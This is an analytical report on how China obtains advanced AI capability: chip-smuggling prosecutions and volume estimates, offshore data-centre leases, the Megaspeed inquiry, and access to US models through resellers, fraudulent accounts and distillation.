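Of the 74 servers that reached China, 50 went through Indonesia, 16 went directly, and eight went through Japan and Hong Kong, according to the Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). Some defendants had set up a company in Japan to help with the route through Japan and Hong Kong. The other 56 servers never left Taiwan. A photograph from Taiwan's coast guard in the Taipei Times' *Tech execs held in China chip smuggling case* shows Super Micro servers in a Keelung warehouse on 20 May. Super Micro says its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests of its two former employees.

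Prosecutors charged eight people over the exports and a ninth in a related case about money allegedly siphoned from a distributor (Taipei Times, 2026), so some reports count eight defendants and others nine. The nine do not include the head of Flying Tiger, who is still wanted. Prosecutors want five-year sentences for four of the defendants, including Chang.

The eight face charges of forgery and breach of trust for allegedly betraying the companies they worked for or dealt with. Prosecutors did not have to show that anyone broke US export rules. Other governments could likewise prosecute chip smugglers who lied to someone, even if their own export laws do not cover the smuggling.

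### Estimates of the number of chips

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. US officials have since alleged that billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware has reached China over the past few years, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe*.

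The court cases allow a rough check because they include enough prices to convert dollar amounts into numbers of chips. Hsu's order from Lenovo came to about $23,000 per chip for bare boards. Lui's 27 servers cost about $281,000 each, or $35,000 per chip if each server held the usual eight. TNW has reported that B300 servers sell in China for around $1 million, close to double the US price, so the US price is probably a little over $60,000 per chip. The table applies the Lenovo price to Hsu's case, Lui's own price to his, and the range from $35,000 to just over $60,000 to the Super Micro case.

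| Case | Deliveries to China, as alleged or estimated by prosecutors | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tampa | 400 A100s | 400 |
| Hsu | About $50 million worth | 2,200 |
| Lui | More than $300 million worth | 8,500 |
| Super Micro, April–May 2025 only | At least $510 million worth | 8,000–14,500 |
| Keelung | 74 servers | 600 |

This comes to between 20,000 and 26,000 chips over about three years, though the true total for these cases is probably higher. The Super Micro defendants allegedly staged thousands of dummy servers, but $510 million would have bought only about 1,000 to 1,800 real ones. Even if they used some dummies more than once, they would hardly have needed so many unless more servers than that were missing. If everything Company-1 bought went to China, that case alone would account for 40,000 to 71,000 chips.

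If the allegations are true, the bottom of the think tank's range for 2024, 10,000 chips, looks too low. Earthmade allegedly received more than $176 million through the scheme that year, enough for about 5,000 chips. Less than a tenth of Company-1's 2024 purchases would bring the total to 10,000, without counting chips moved by smugglers who haven't been caught.

The top of the range is much harder to test. At $35,000 each, 300,000 chips would cost $10.5 billion in a single year. The officials spoke of billions of dollars over several years, which is consistent with that figure but only weakly supports it.

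Any estimate based on known cases depends on what share of smuggled chips the authorities detect. With 20,000 known chips, the total is 40,000 if they detect half and 400,000 if they detect a twentieth. Nobody has a good way to measure that share. Several of these investigations became public a year or more after the shipments, so the share detected for a recent year will keep rising.

Another method is to estimate how many advanced chips China has and subtract those it bought legally. Small errors in the two totals produce a large error in the difference. Suppose that China had a million chips and had bought 900,000 of them legally, and that each figure could be wrong by 10%. The difference is 100,000, but if the errors are independent its margin of error is about 135,000, so the estimate would be consistent with no smuggling. The legal total also changes with US export rules. The United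 States began to require licences for Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and allowed some sales to resume later that year.

A count of chips also treats an A100 and a B300 as equal, though the B300 is many times more powerful. Flying Tiger's 600 or so chips could do far more computing than Janford's 400. Prices in China are also a poor guide to the volume of smuggling. The reported mark-up on B300 servers suggests that the controls make them scarce and expensive there, but the price could double whether smugglers bring in a few servers or many, as long as supply falls short of demand.

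### Who organised and paid for the shipments

People on the selling side seem to have started several of these schemes. In Tampa, Ho, Chen and Li allegedly identified customers in China before placing orders through Janford and another US company (Fortune, 2025). Jay Clayton, then the US attorney in Manhattan, said the alleged Super Micro scheme was meant to drive sales and generate revenue.

In Keelung, two men named Chen at Flying Tiger allegedly decided in February 2025 to resell servers for profit and then looked for a buyer. The first one they found could not pay. By then Flying Tiger had received two servers, and the head of Albatron, a Super Micro distributor, referred Flying Tiger to a buyer in China. A trader who had heard about the servers from a Super Micro sales manager found another Chinese buyer for the next 64. This looks more like ordinary wholesale trading than a procurement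 agency buying items from a list.

The Chen who is still wanted allegedly received more than $21.2 million from the 74 servers, or about $286,000 each. If TNW's prices apply, this was more than half of the mark-up, and the rest would have gone to the other middlemen or covered costs.

Customers in China, or companies acting for them, often finance the purchases. Hsu paid his supplier about $53 million and received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China. US Attorney Nicholas Ganjei described Hao Global as a shell with "virtually no assets or resources", according to KEDT. The Wire China reported that a company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025, and that two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit. A supplier's regulatory filings described Fortune Global as a subsidiary of Shengda. Shengda did not respond to The Wire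 China's questions, but Fortune Global's website went offline after the reporters got in touch.

The Tampa defendants allegedly received $3.89 million from China. Earthmade's $176 million came from two shipping companies based in Malaysia. Shipping companies normally charge to move goods and do not pay for them, so these two were probably passing on someone else's money. The Justice Department's announcement of the Super Micro charges does not identify who financed Company-1's purchases.

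Lui's indictment is the only filing in these cases known to allege a state buyer. The Los Angeles Times reported that he allegedly sold servers to the Chinese government, while Tom's Hardware, drawing on the Justice Department's press release, listed the government as one of several buyers. Neither report names an agency, so the government buyer could be anything from a military institute to a provincial office. The other filings refer only to customers or companies in China. The Tampa indictment cites China's plans to use AI in weapons design and surveillance as the reason for the export controls, but it does not allege that Janford's chips went to any such programme.

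## Offshore data centres and rented computing power

In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data. They planned to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there and take the models back to China, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by Fortune (2025). The engineers only needed to carry files, whereas a chip smuggler has to get heavy machines with serial numbers past customs. Training produces a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and a company can take a copy home and run the model on whatever chips it has.

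Most customers can use the chips over a network without travelling. The export papers can be entirely accurate, because the data centre's operator does receive and keep the chips.

### Subsidiaries, cloud providers and exclusive leases

A Chinese company that wants to own the machines can have a foreign subsidiary buy and house them. The company then has full control, but company registers often show who owns the subsidiary, so a government can restrict sales to the subsidiary with a rule about ownership.

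A company that rents computing power from a cloud provider uses chips that someone else holds. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200. An Indonesian company operated the chips in Jakarta, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, which described the arrangement as legal.

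Under an exclusive lease, one customer takes most or all of a data centre for years. Datasection, a Japanese company that used to sell marketing services, owns Nvidia Blackwell chips near Osaka, and the Chinese technology company Tencent is reportedly their only user. ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*, a Russian summary of *Financial Times* reporting, gives the terms. In July 2025 Datasection signed a $406 million contract and agreed to pay $272 million for 5,000 chips. It later made an $800 million deal for a site in Sydney, where the first 10,000 chips were to cost $521 million. NowNaw, a Tokyo company, reportedly acts as intermediary. Datasection has not named the customer, and says that Nvidia and the US Commerce Department approved its use of the chips.

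Leasing may well have been cheaper than smuggling. The Osaka contract was worth about one and a half times the price of the chips and presumably also covered electricity and maintenance, whereas smuggled B300 servers reportedly sold in China for close to twice the US price. But a customer who leases chips does not keep them when the lease ends, and may lose access sooner. Datasection can cancel the contract if US rules change, and it expected to find a new customer after a stoppage of perhaps a week.

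### What was legal before November 2026

The United States required anyone sending restricted chips to China, by any route, to have a licence. Since November 2023 it had also required a licence to export them to other countries if the company receiving them had its headquarters or ultimate parent in China.

In 2025 it became disputed whether this headquarters rule was still in force. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of chip controls, had moved the requirement to a different part of the regulations. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and not enforce it. A seller could argue that the headquarters rule therefore no longer applied either. Quartz (2026) reported that the question was whether Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia had been able to buy Blackwell chips without a licence.

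On 31 May 2026 BIS answered that the requirement had applied all along because it predated the Diffusion Rule. But BIS (2026) also told genuine data-centre operators that they did not have to stop using chips they already had, which makes it harder to believe that the rule had always been clear.

Renting computing power was generally legal if the operator had no Chinese parent, because the controls applied to whoever received the chips, and the tenant received none. Members of Congress saw this as a gap, and the House of Representatives voted 369–22 for a Remote Access Security Act, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register required some licence applicants to list their remote users from China and seven other places, but it did not cover operators who needed no licence. Much of this renting came under licensing only on 19 November 2026, through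 a new rule.

A lawful lease can still hide a prohibited transfer. The operator may secretly belong to a Chinese company, or the servers may be moved from the data centre to China. Investigators have looked into both possibilities in the case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore.

### Megaspeed's owners and purchases

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer. Los Angeles Times' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* traces its ownership through company records. In March 2023 it took its present name, and all its shares went to Huang Le Ltd., a British Virgin Islands company. Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, a businesswoman who became a director at the same time. By November she was no longer a director, and the shares had gone to an entity owned by the Singaporean businessman Tan Yong Pong.

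The headquarters rule appeared in the same month, and a company with a Singaporean owner and head office would fall outside it. No public evidence connects the transfer to the rule, so the timing may be a coincidence.

Megaspeed's share register did not reliably show who ran the company. The Singapore government described Alice Huang as its chief executive, chairperson and one of its key controllers when it investigated her in 2025. Culper Research, a short seller that profits when share prices fall, quoted an employee as saying she was "actually still our boss". Megaspeed says she left in August 2025.

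Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a partner within four days of the company's creation in 2023, Bloomberg reported in *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, published in The Straits Times. Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia. Shilov reported in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* that by mid-2024 Megaspeed had committed to buying $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips over the next year. Its total assets rose about 90-fold during 2024, to almost $3 billion. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that works from trade and company records, puts Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025 at $4.6 billion.

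A larger figure, $13.3 billion, comes from internal documents that Reuters reviewed. Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts* reproduces the findings, which cover 110 contract approvals in 2024 and 2025. The total includes customer deposits, loans and data-centre agreements as well as equipment, so it probably counts some money more than once.

Some of the largest entries involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. One records a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and another a $1.52 billion order for 440 Blackwell systems. Both come to about $3.45 million per system, far more than an eight-chip server costs, so these were probably full racks of 72 chips. The matching prices also suggest that the deposit covered the whole cost of the hardware. If so, Alibaba was paying in advance for machines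 that Megaspeed bought on its behalf and rented to it. The difference between renting and selling matters because selling the racks to Apex would have required a licence, at least on BIS's reading of the headquarters rule.

The documents do not show any hardware reaching China, and they do not identify who used the computing power.

### The inquiries and the blacklisting

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after detecting suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) sets out the timeline that the Commerce and Justice departments published in mid-November 2026. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected Megaspeed in Singapore. The Justice Department then took over the criminal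 investigation.

Singapore had meanwhile started its own inquiry without knowing about the American one. In March 2025 the home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said an anonymous tip-off had led police to investigate servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia, according to his ministry's transcript. Police and customs had been looking into several companies, including Megaspeed, since February. They wanted to know whether the servers had left Malaysia, contrary to what the companies had declared.

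Singapore learned of the US interest on 24 June, when BIS agents arrived to check the servers. Police interviewed Alice Huang that day and impounded her passport. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* reports that in February 2026 they concluded they had insufficient evidence of an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for playing down her role at Megaspeed, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering Singapore. Inquiries into Megaspeed and six other people continue, but none of the six has been in Singapore since the inquiries began.

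The decision not to charge her is weak evidence about where the servers went. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so the police were looking for lies told in Singapore. To prove that someone had lied, they needed records from the United States and the destination countries, and the ministry says repeated requests to American authorities about Super Micro produced little help.

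Megaspeed may have continued buying chips after Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Chris McGuire, a former US official who now studies China and technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, said it did, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). He asked whether the ban had covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries. The effect of a chipmaker's refusal to sell also depends on whether the server makers and resellers who handle its chips cooperate.

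The US government did not act publicly until 23 November 2026, when the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* names the six and describes them all as affiliates, although one of them, Apex, is a subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips. Republican senator Pete Ricketts demanded an explanation for the delay, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already complained in public, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

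The department had added nobody to the list since October 2025, and had held off listing companies besides Megaspeed, including the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. The delay in listing Megaspeed looks more like part of a general freeze than special treatment, though Democratic lawmakers are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the department.

McGuire also doubts that the listing will have much effect. Commerce left out a designation known as Footnote 4, which extends an Entity List entry to more foreign-made goods, and most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan. But another US rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. So the omission probably matters more for weaker chips. The listing still makes officials likely to refuse any licence Megaspeed requests for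 advanced chips.

### The intelligence allegation

A *New York Times* report, as summarised by the Los Angeles Times, suggested that US officials thought Alice Huang was spying for China, and that her recruiters may have hoped she could make Nvidia more willing to supply advanced chips there. Other accounts are more cautious. US officials told NPR that she had been in contact with a Chinese spy agency, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* notes that CNN found officials disagreed about the evidence of recruitment. Mint's *Nvidia’s China link revealed* reports that US authorities had said they had no evidence that Chinese intelligence directed her to spy on Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her.

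Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 12 November 2026 that the Justice Department had not reached a conclusion. Asked whether she was a spy, President Trump said he didn't know if anyone had determined that yet. China calls the accusation groundless. The Associated Press could not reach her for comment. Singapore did not investigate her for espionage, and no prosecutor had announced charges against her by early December.

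Most of these statements could be true together. A businesswoman can have contact with an intelligence service without working for it, and someone recruited to help China obtain chips need not have orders to spy on a particular man. The claim of contact is the easiest to believe, but it is weak evidence that the Chinese government had any part in Megaspeed's purchases. Alibaba had an obvious commercial reason to pay for them.

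### Nvidia's checks on its customer

US export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have used such chips by renting computing power in data centres abroad. In 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with hard drives of training data and used rented servers containing Nvidia chips. Because the chips stay outside China, controls on exporting them there may not cover this use. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers.

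In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Huang (2026) said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them to China. He said he had not believed that Megaspeed was doing so. A seller can avoid forming such a belief by not looking very hard, but Nvidia did look to some extent. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, he told senators that servers often sit in boxes at a data centre for weeks or months, and that Nvidia got the impression that "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on the no-sell list, though Huang said the company still had no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed.

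It is unclear who was responsible for these checks. Lawmakers said that Huang had described Teter as responsible for export compliance, but that Teter told them he was not. Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, along with a board committee on export controls. The Justice Department has subpoenaed the company but does not regard it as a target, according to NPR's source.

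Nvidia is also requiring customers to use software that tracks its chips. The software could reveal that a rack has moved from Malaysia to Shanghai, but location data would not show that a customer in Shanghai was remotely using a rack in Malaysia.

### Blackwell hardware in Shanghai

In late November 2026 Bloomberg found Nvidia Blackwell hardware listed at a Shanghai data centre called the Yangtze River Delta Project. Shanghai Shuoyao, a Chinese company, had offered a rack as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan, and the loan filing included the rack's serial number. Bloomberg entered the number into the public warranty database of Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, which returned a model name matching the GB300 NVL72. This rack holds 72 chips and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had once said such systems were too big to smuggle.

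A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, listed a server with an earlier Blackwell chip and 32 servers with H200s. A leasing firm owned by a local government agency in Shanghai had lent it 90 million yuan. Lenders want collateral that exists and that they can sell, so a borrower's description to a lender is better evidence than an advertisement. The serial number strengthens the evidence for the rack, but it does not show how the rack reached China, and Gigabyte would not say who first bought it.

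Other machines may have come through Malaysia. Customs data show that in May 2025 Kezhan received an $11 million air shipment from there described as "storage chassis". The units cost about $264,000 each, which is too much for a storage chassis but about right for a server with H100-type chips, and the shipment was listed under the product code for computing servers.

Megaspeed has close links to the Shanghai project, but Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted hardware to the site. Shuoyao confirms that it provides services to Megaspeed and calls the relationship ordinary commercial cooperation. In 2024 Megaspeed showed investors a picture of the project and described it as its largest data centre, without naming the country. The Chinese news outlet Caixin says Alice Huang controls the Japanese company that owns most of Kezhan. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

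Reuters found more equipment in a Chinese central-bank registry of assets used to secure financing. Companies linked to Alice Huang's family and associates had listed up to 764 AI servers and modules, worth $270 million, according to Business Standard's *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 million in AI servers in China*. An arm of AVIC, a state-backed aviation and defence group, financed 128 of the servers. Much of the equipment was at the same Shanghai site. Tencent agreed with the district government in 2020 to develop an AI computing centre, but denies developing or operating the site.

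These records do not show that the chips were restricted. One entry gives a combined speed of 989 petaflops for 1,024 chips, or nearly one petaflop each, which is about what an H100 can do. But until late 2023 Nvidia could lawfully sell China the H800, which is about as fast.

### Chinese-owned buyers in the United States

A Chinese-owned company can also buy chips inside the United States, because the headquarters rule covers only destinations outside the country. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (November 2026) identified two such buyers.

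RiCloud AI, a data-centre company in San Jose, belongs to Yuxing InfoTech, which is based in Shenzhen. RiCloud became an Nvidia partner ten weeks after it was incorporated. In 2026 it agreed to lease 300 B300 servers for $120 million to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese whisky importer that had earned $609,000 the year before. Yuxing's chairman, Li Qiang, also became chairman of Agencia. Agencia has presented its move into data centres as part of a review of opportunities outside whisky. The US government has not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of wrongdoing, and CBS did not report who would ultimately use the servers.

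The other company, Aivres, builds servers around Nvidia's chips and holds the highest tier of Nvidia partnership. It used to share the name of its Chinese parent, Inspur, but changed its own name after the United States blacklisted Inspur companies in March 2023. Aivres itself is not on the blacklist. *The New York Times* found that it exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to South-East Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, including about $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips. The chips went to Megaspeed and another cloud company, Aolani, which served Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

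Aivres may have broken no rule by selling to operators without a Chinese parent company. The same trade could have involved a Chinese-owned supplier and Chinese users, with only the operator between them counting as non-Chinese.

### How much Chinese AI depends on rented chips

There is no published figure for the share of Chinese AI development that uses rented foreign chips, but the known deals are large. Alibaba's Apex paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies for computing capacity in South-East Asia. Senator Maria Cantwell has cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models on advanced Nvidia chips abroad, so at least some of this capacity was used to develop new models as well as run existing ones.

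The INF Tech and Datasection deals cover about 17,000 Blackwell chips. If the 615 systems in Apex's deposit were 72-chip racks, they would add about 44,000, for a total of roughly 61,000. That would be more than twice the 20,000 to 26,000 chips that smugglers took to China, based on prosecutors' allegations and estimates, and most of the smuggled chips were older and slower. The comparison is rough because the number of Apex systems installed is unknown and smuggling is harder to count.

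Purchases by subsidiaries could be larger still. Tom's Hardware reported a claim that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries had acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced chips while the headquarters rule was in doubt. At the price Datasection paid in Osaka, about $54,000 per chip, 200,000 chips would cost about $11 billion. Nvidia's accounts suggest that spending on this scale is possible. When Nvidia began to classify customers by headquarters instead of billing address, it attributed another $7.9 billion of its 2024 sales to Chinese companies. But that sum covers the year before the dispute and may include products that needed no licence.

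In 2026, Chinese companies were still planning to rent computing power abroad. A data centre in Malaysia called A201, due to open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's most advanced servers, was expected to supply a large Chinese technology company, according to *The New York Times* as summarised in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. Analysts at Bernstein Research thought Chinese technology groups might prefer renting from foreign clouds to buying chips, even after the United States approved H200 sales to China. Some of the demand for rented computing power may therefore reflect convenience or cost as well as need.

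## How AI models and their abilities are supplied

A company that rents chips abroad still needs a model to run on them. It can train one from scratch, or obtain a finished model, or some of a model's abilities, from a more advanced developer. The table sets out four ways to do this.

| Route | What the recipient gets | What it must still supply | Does a controlled item cross a border? |
|---|---|---|---|
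| Open release of weights | A complete copy of the model, to keep and alter | Chips to run it, and data and engineers to adapt it | No, under US rules. China has proposed controls on some models |
| Access through resellers and false accounts | Answers, for as long as the account works | Money, and a false identity or a reseller who has one | No. The model stays on the provider's machines |
| Distillation | Answers to use as training material | Another model to train, chips and engineers | Usually not. The answers are mostly ordinary text and computer code |
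| Theft of weights | A complete copy of the model | Chips, and software to run it | Only if the weights are controlled, and the United States no longer has a rule written for them |

### Published and stolen weights

Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are important suppliers of open-weight models, so much of the supply by this route goes from China to other countries. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, explains that developers can run an open-weight model on their own machines and train it further. They do not necessarily get the training data or an unrestricted right to pass the model on.

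Getting the hardware to run a model can be harder than downloading it. A model with two trillion parameters (the individual learned numbers) takes up about two terabytes at one byte per parameter. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so anyone running the model, including someone who stole it, would need 25 of them just to hold the parameters.

There is little public evidence that anyone has stolen the weights of a leading model. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Trade secrets can include chip designs and software, so the charge does not imply that he took a model. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic vs Alibaba* (2026) mentions that the White House suspected China had gained access to Mythos,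 a model with advanced cybersecurity skills from the US developer Anthropic, but that access could have been through a false account, which would not provide the weights.

### The trade in accounts

Anthropic does not sell commercial access to its Claude models in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Customers in China can use a proxy service, which forwards their requests through accounts that look legitimate. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes the businesses behind these services. Account farms open accounts in bulk, verification platforms supply phone numbers for the sign-up checks, and identity brokers create false credentials. Some sellers keep prices low by pooling free credits or reselling unused quotas, which may be legal. Others use stolen payment cards or access keys stolen from companies.

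One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It mixed requests from AI developers with those of unrelated customers, which made the developers harder to spot. Many customers only want to use the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in places where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

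A reseller can also save the conversations that pass through it and sell them. Anthropic says that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought such transcripts from data vendors. It also says that another developer, MiniMax, set up its own proxy service through a shell company with no visible connection to it. The service sells only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that the service exists to collect training material, which is plausible, though a company might also sell the American models because customers want them.

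### What OpenAI and Anthropic have reported

OpenAI wrote to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026. The News International quotes the company as saying that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through "obfuscated third-party routers", and that the employees had written code to collect answers for distillation. DeepSeek did not immediately respond. According to the Taipei Times, OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025.

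Eleven days later, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September it described further campaigns and named seven Chinese developers in all.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
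| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | None | Over 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | None | No count; allegedly bought transcripts |

Anthropic had already written to two senators about Alibaba in June. Tom's Hardware (2026) gives the totals in that letter as about 25,000 accounts and 28.8 million exchanges, which Punto Informatico dates to between 22 April and 5 June. If that count and the September one are both complete, at least 122 million exchanges came after 5 June. That is more than two million a day, over three times the earlier rate. Either the campaign grew after Anthropic detected it, or the June count missed much of the traffic. Anthropic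 says that when it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much training material a company collected. Anthropic attributed more than three million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, but most of them served to clean up answers that Zhipu already had. Alibaba also allegedly used Claude for ordinary engineering work on its own systems. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and passed off the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. It saved at least some of these exchanges for training.

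Anthropic says it identified who was responsible using network addresses, the technical data attached to requests, and information from other companies that had seen the same activity. The volume of requests would be weak evidence, since a proxy hides its customers. Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched the Moonshot traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. It checked the timing of MiniMax's requests against the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

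If accurate, the links to named staff are strong evidence. But Anthropic published its conclusions without the underlying records, and it competes with the companies it accuses. OpenAI's separate complaint about DeepSeek gives some support, although OpenAI is a competitor too. On 8 September the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese developers of the same practice. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun, and reports that none responded to requests for comment. The agencies' accusation is better corroboration than OpenAI's complaint, but it may be based partly on the American companies' data.

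China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the accusation was groundless and that distillation is a neutral technique that developers use worldwide. Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* quotes the ministry's claim that American companies have themselves disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models. The ministry also objected to the geographic restrictions in US companies' user agreements. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (2026) reports that US critics had made a related charge of double standards in February, pointing to Anthropic's own copyright settlement.

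These replies mostly defend the practice without addressing the false accounts. An American company that distils a Chinese open model usually has the developer's permission to download it, so it doesn't need to invent an identity.

### How much of Chinese progress distillation explains

According to CyberScoop, the US agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' development strategy. They also said that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the cost of the data the company had obtained through distillation. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, according to The Straits Times'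 *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

Chinese researchers have openly described some of their use of OpenAI models to produce training material. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents and other documents. In one paper, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. In April 2025 Alibaba's own researchers described using OpenAI models to write training material in languages other than Chinese. A few thousand good answers can therefore be useful, but in each case the researchers were improving a particular skill in an existing model.

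A rough calculation also suggests that the exchanges would supply only a small part of the data used in a large model's initial training. If each of Alibaba's 151 million alleged exchanges yielded 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, the total would be about 150 billion tokens. Developers typically begin by training a large model on tens of trillions, so the share would be small even if long coding sessions raised the total tenfold. Distilled data could matter far more in the later stages of training, when developers use much less data to teach a model to reason and carry out tasks, the abilities that Anthropic says the campaigns targeted. Anthropic also says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it does not say how large the gains were.

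American companies' efforts to block distillation suggest that Chinese developers depend to some extent on American models' answers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people who said that Z.ai's next flagship model, due in November, was late partly because of these safeguards. The safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, which had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. Z.ai still released a smaller model that month, with a new design that it says matches models about three to four times the size. Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost its overseas computing power, and nobody has estimated that large an effect from losing distillation.

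Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model, and credits changes to the model's architecture. Both could have contributed. Test scores may also overstate Chinese developers' progress. ASIS International reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April that distilled products could appear to match American ones on select benchmarks. On the available evidence, distillation has saved Chinese developers time and money, especially in reasoning and coding, but it has not been proven to be the main cause of their progress.

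### The US control on closed weights

In January 2025 the United States created its first export control on model weights, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The control covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Exporters would have needed a licence for any destination, with an exception for companies from 18 listed places, including the United States, that stored the weights securely. Officials would have applied a presumption of denial for customers based outside those places. The rule also covered some weights that developers produced abroad on controlled American chips.

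The American control exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, because there is little point in withholding a model when anyone can download a better one. Every release of a stronger open model, including a Chinese one, would therefore have narrowed the control.

According to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025), companies never had to comply with the rule because the Commerce Department dropped it in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect. The department formally removed the control on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that restricted rented computing power, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

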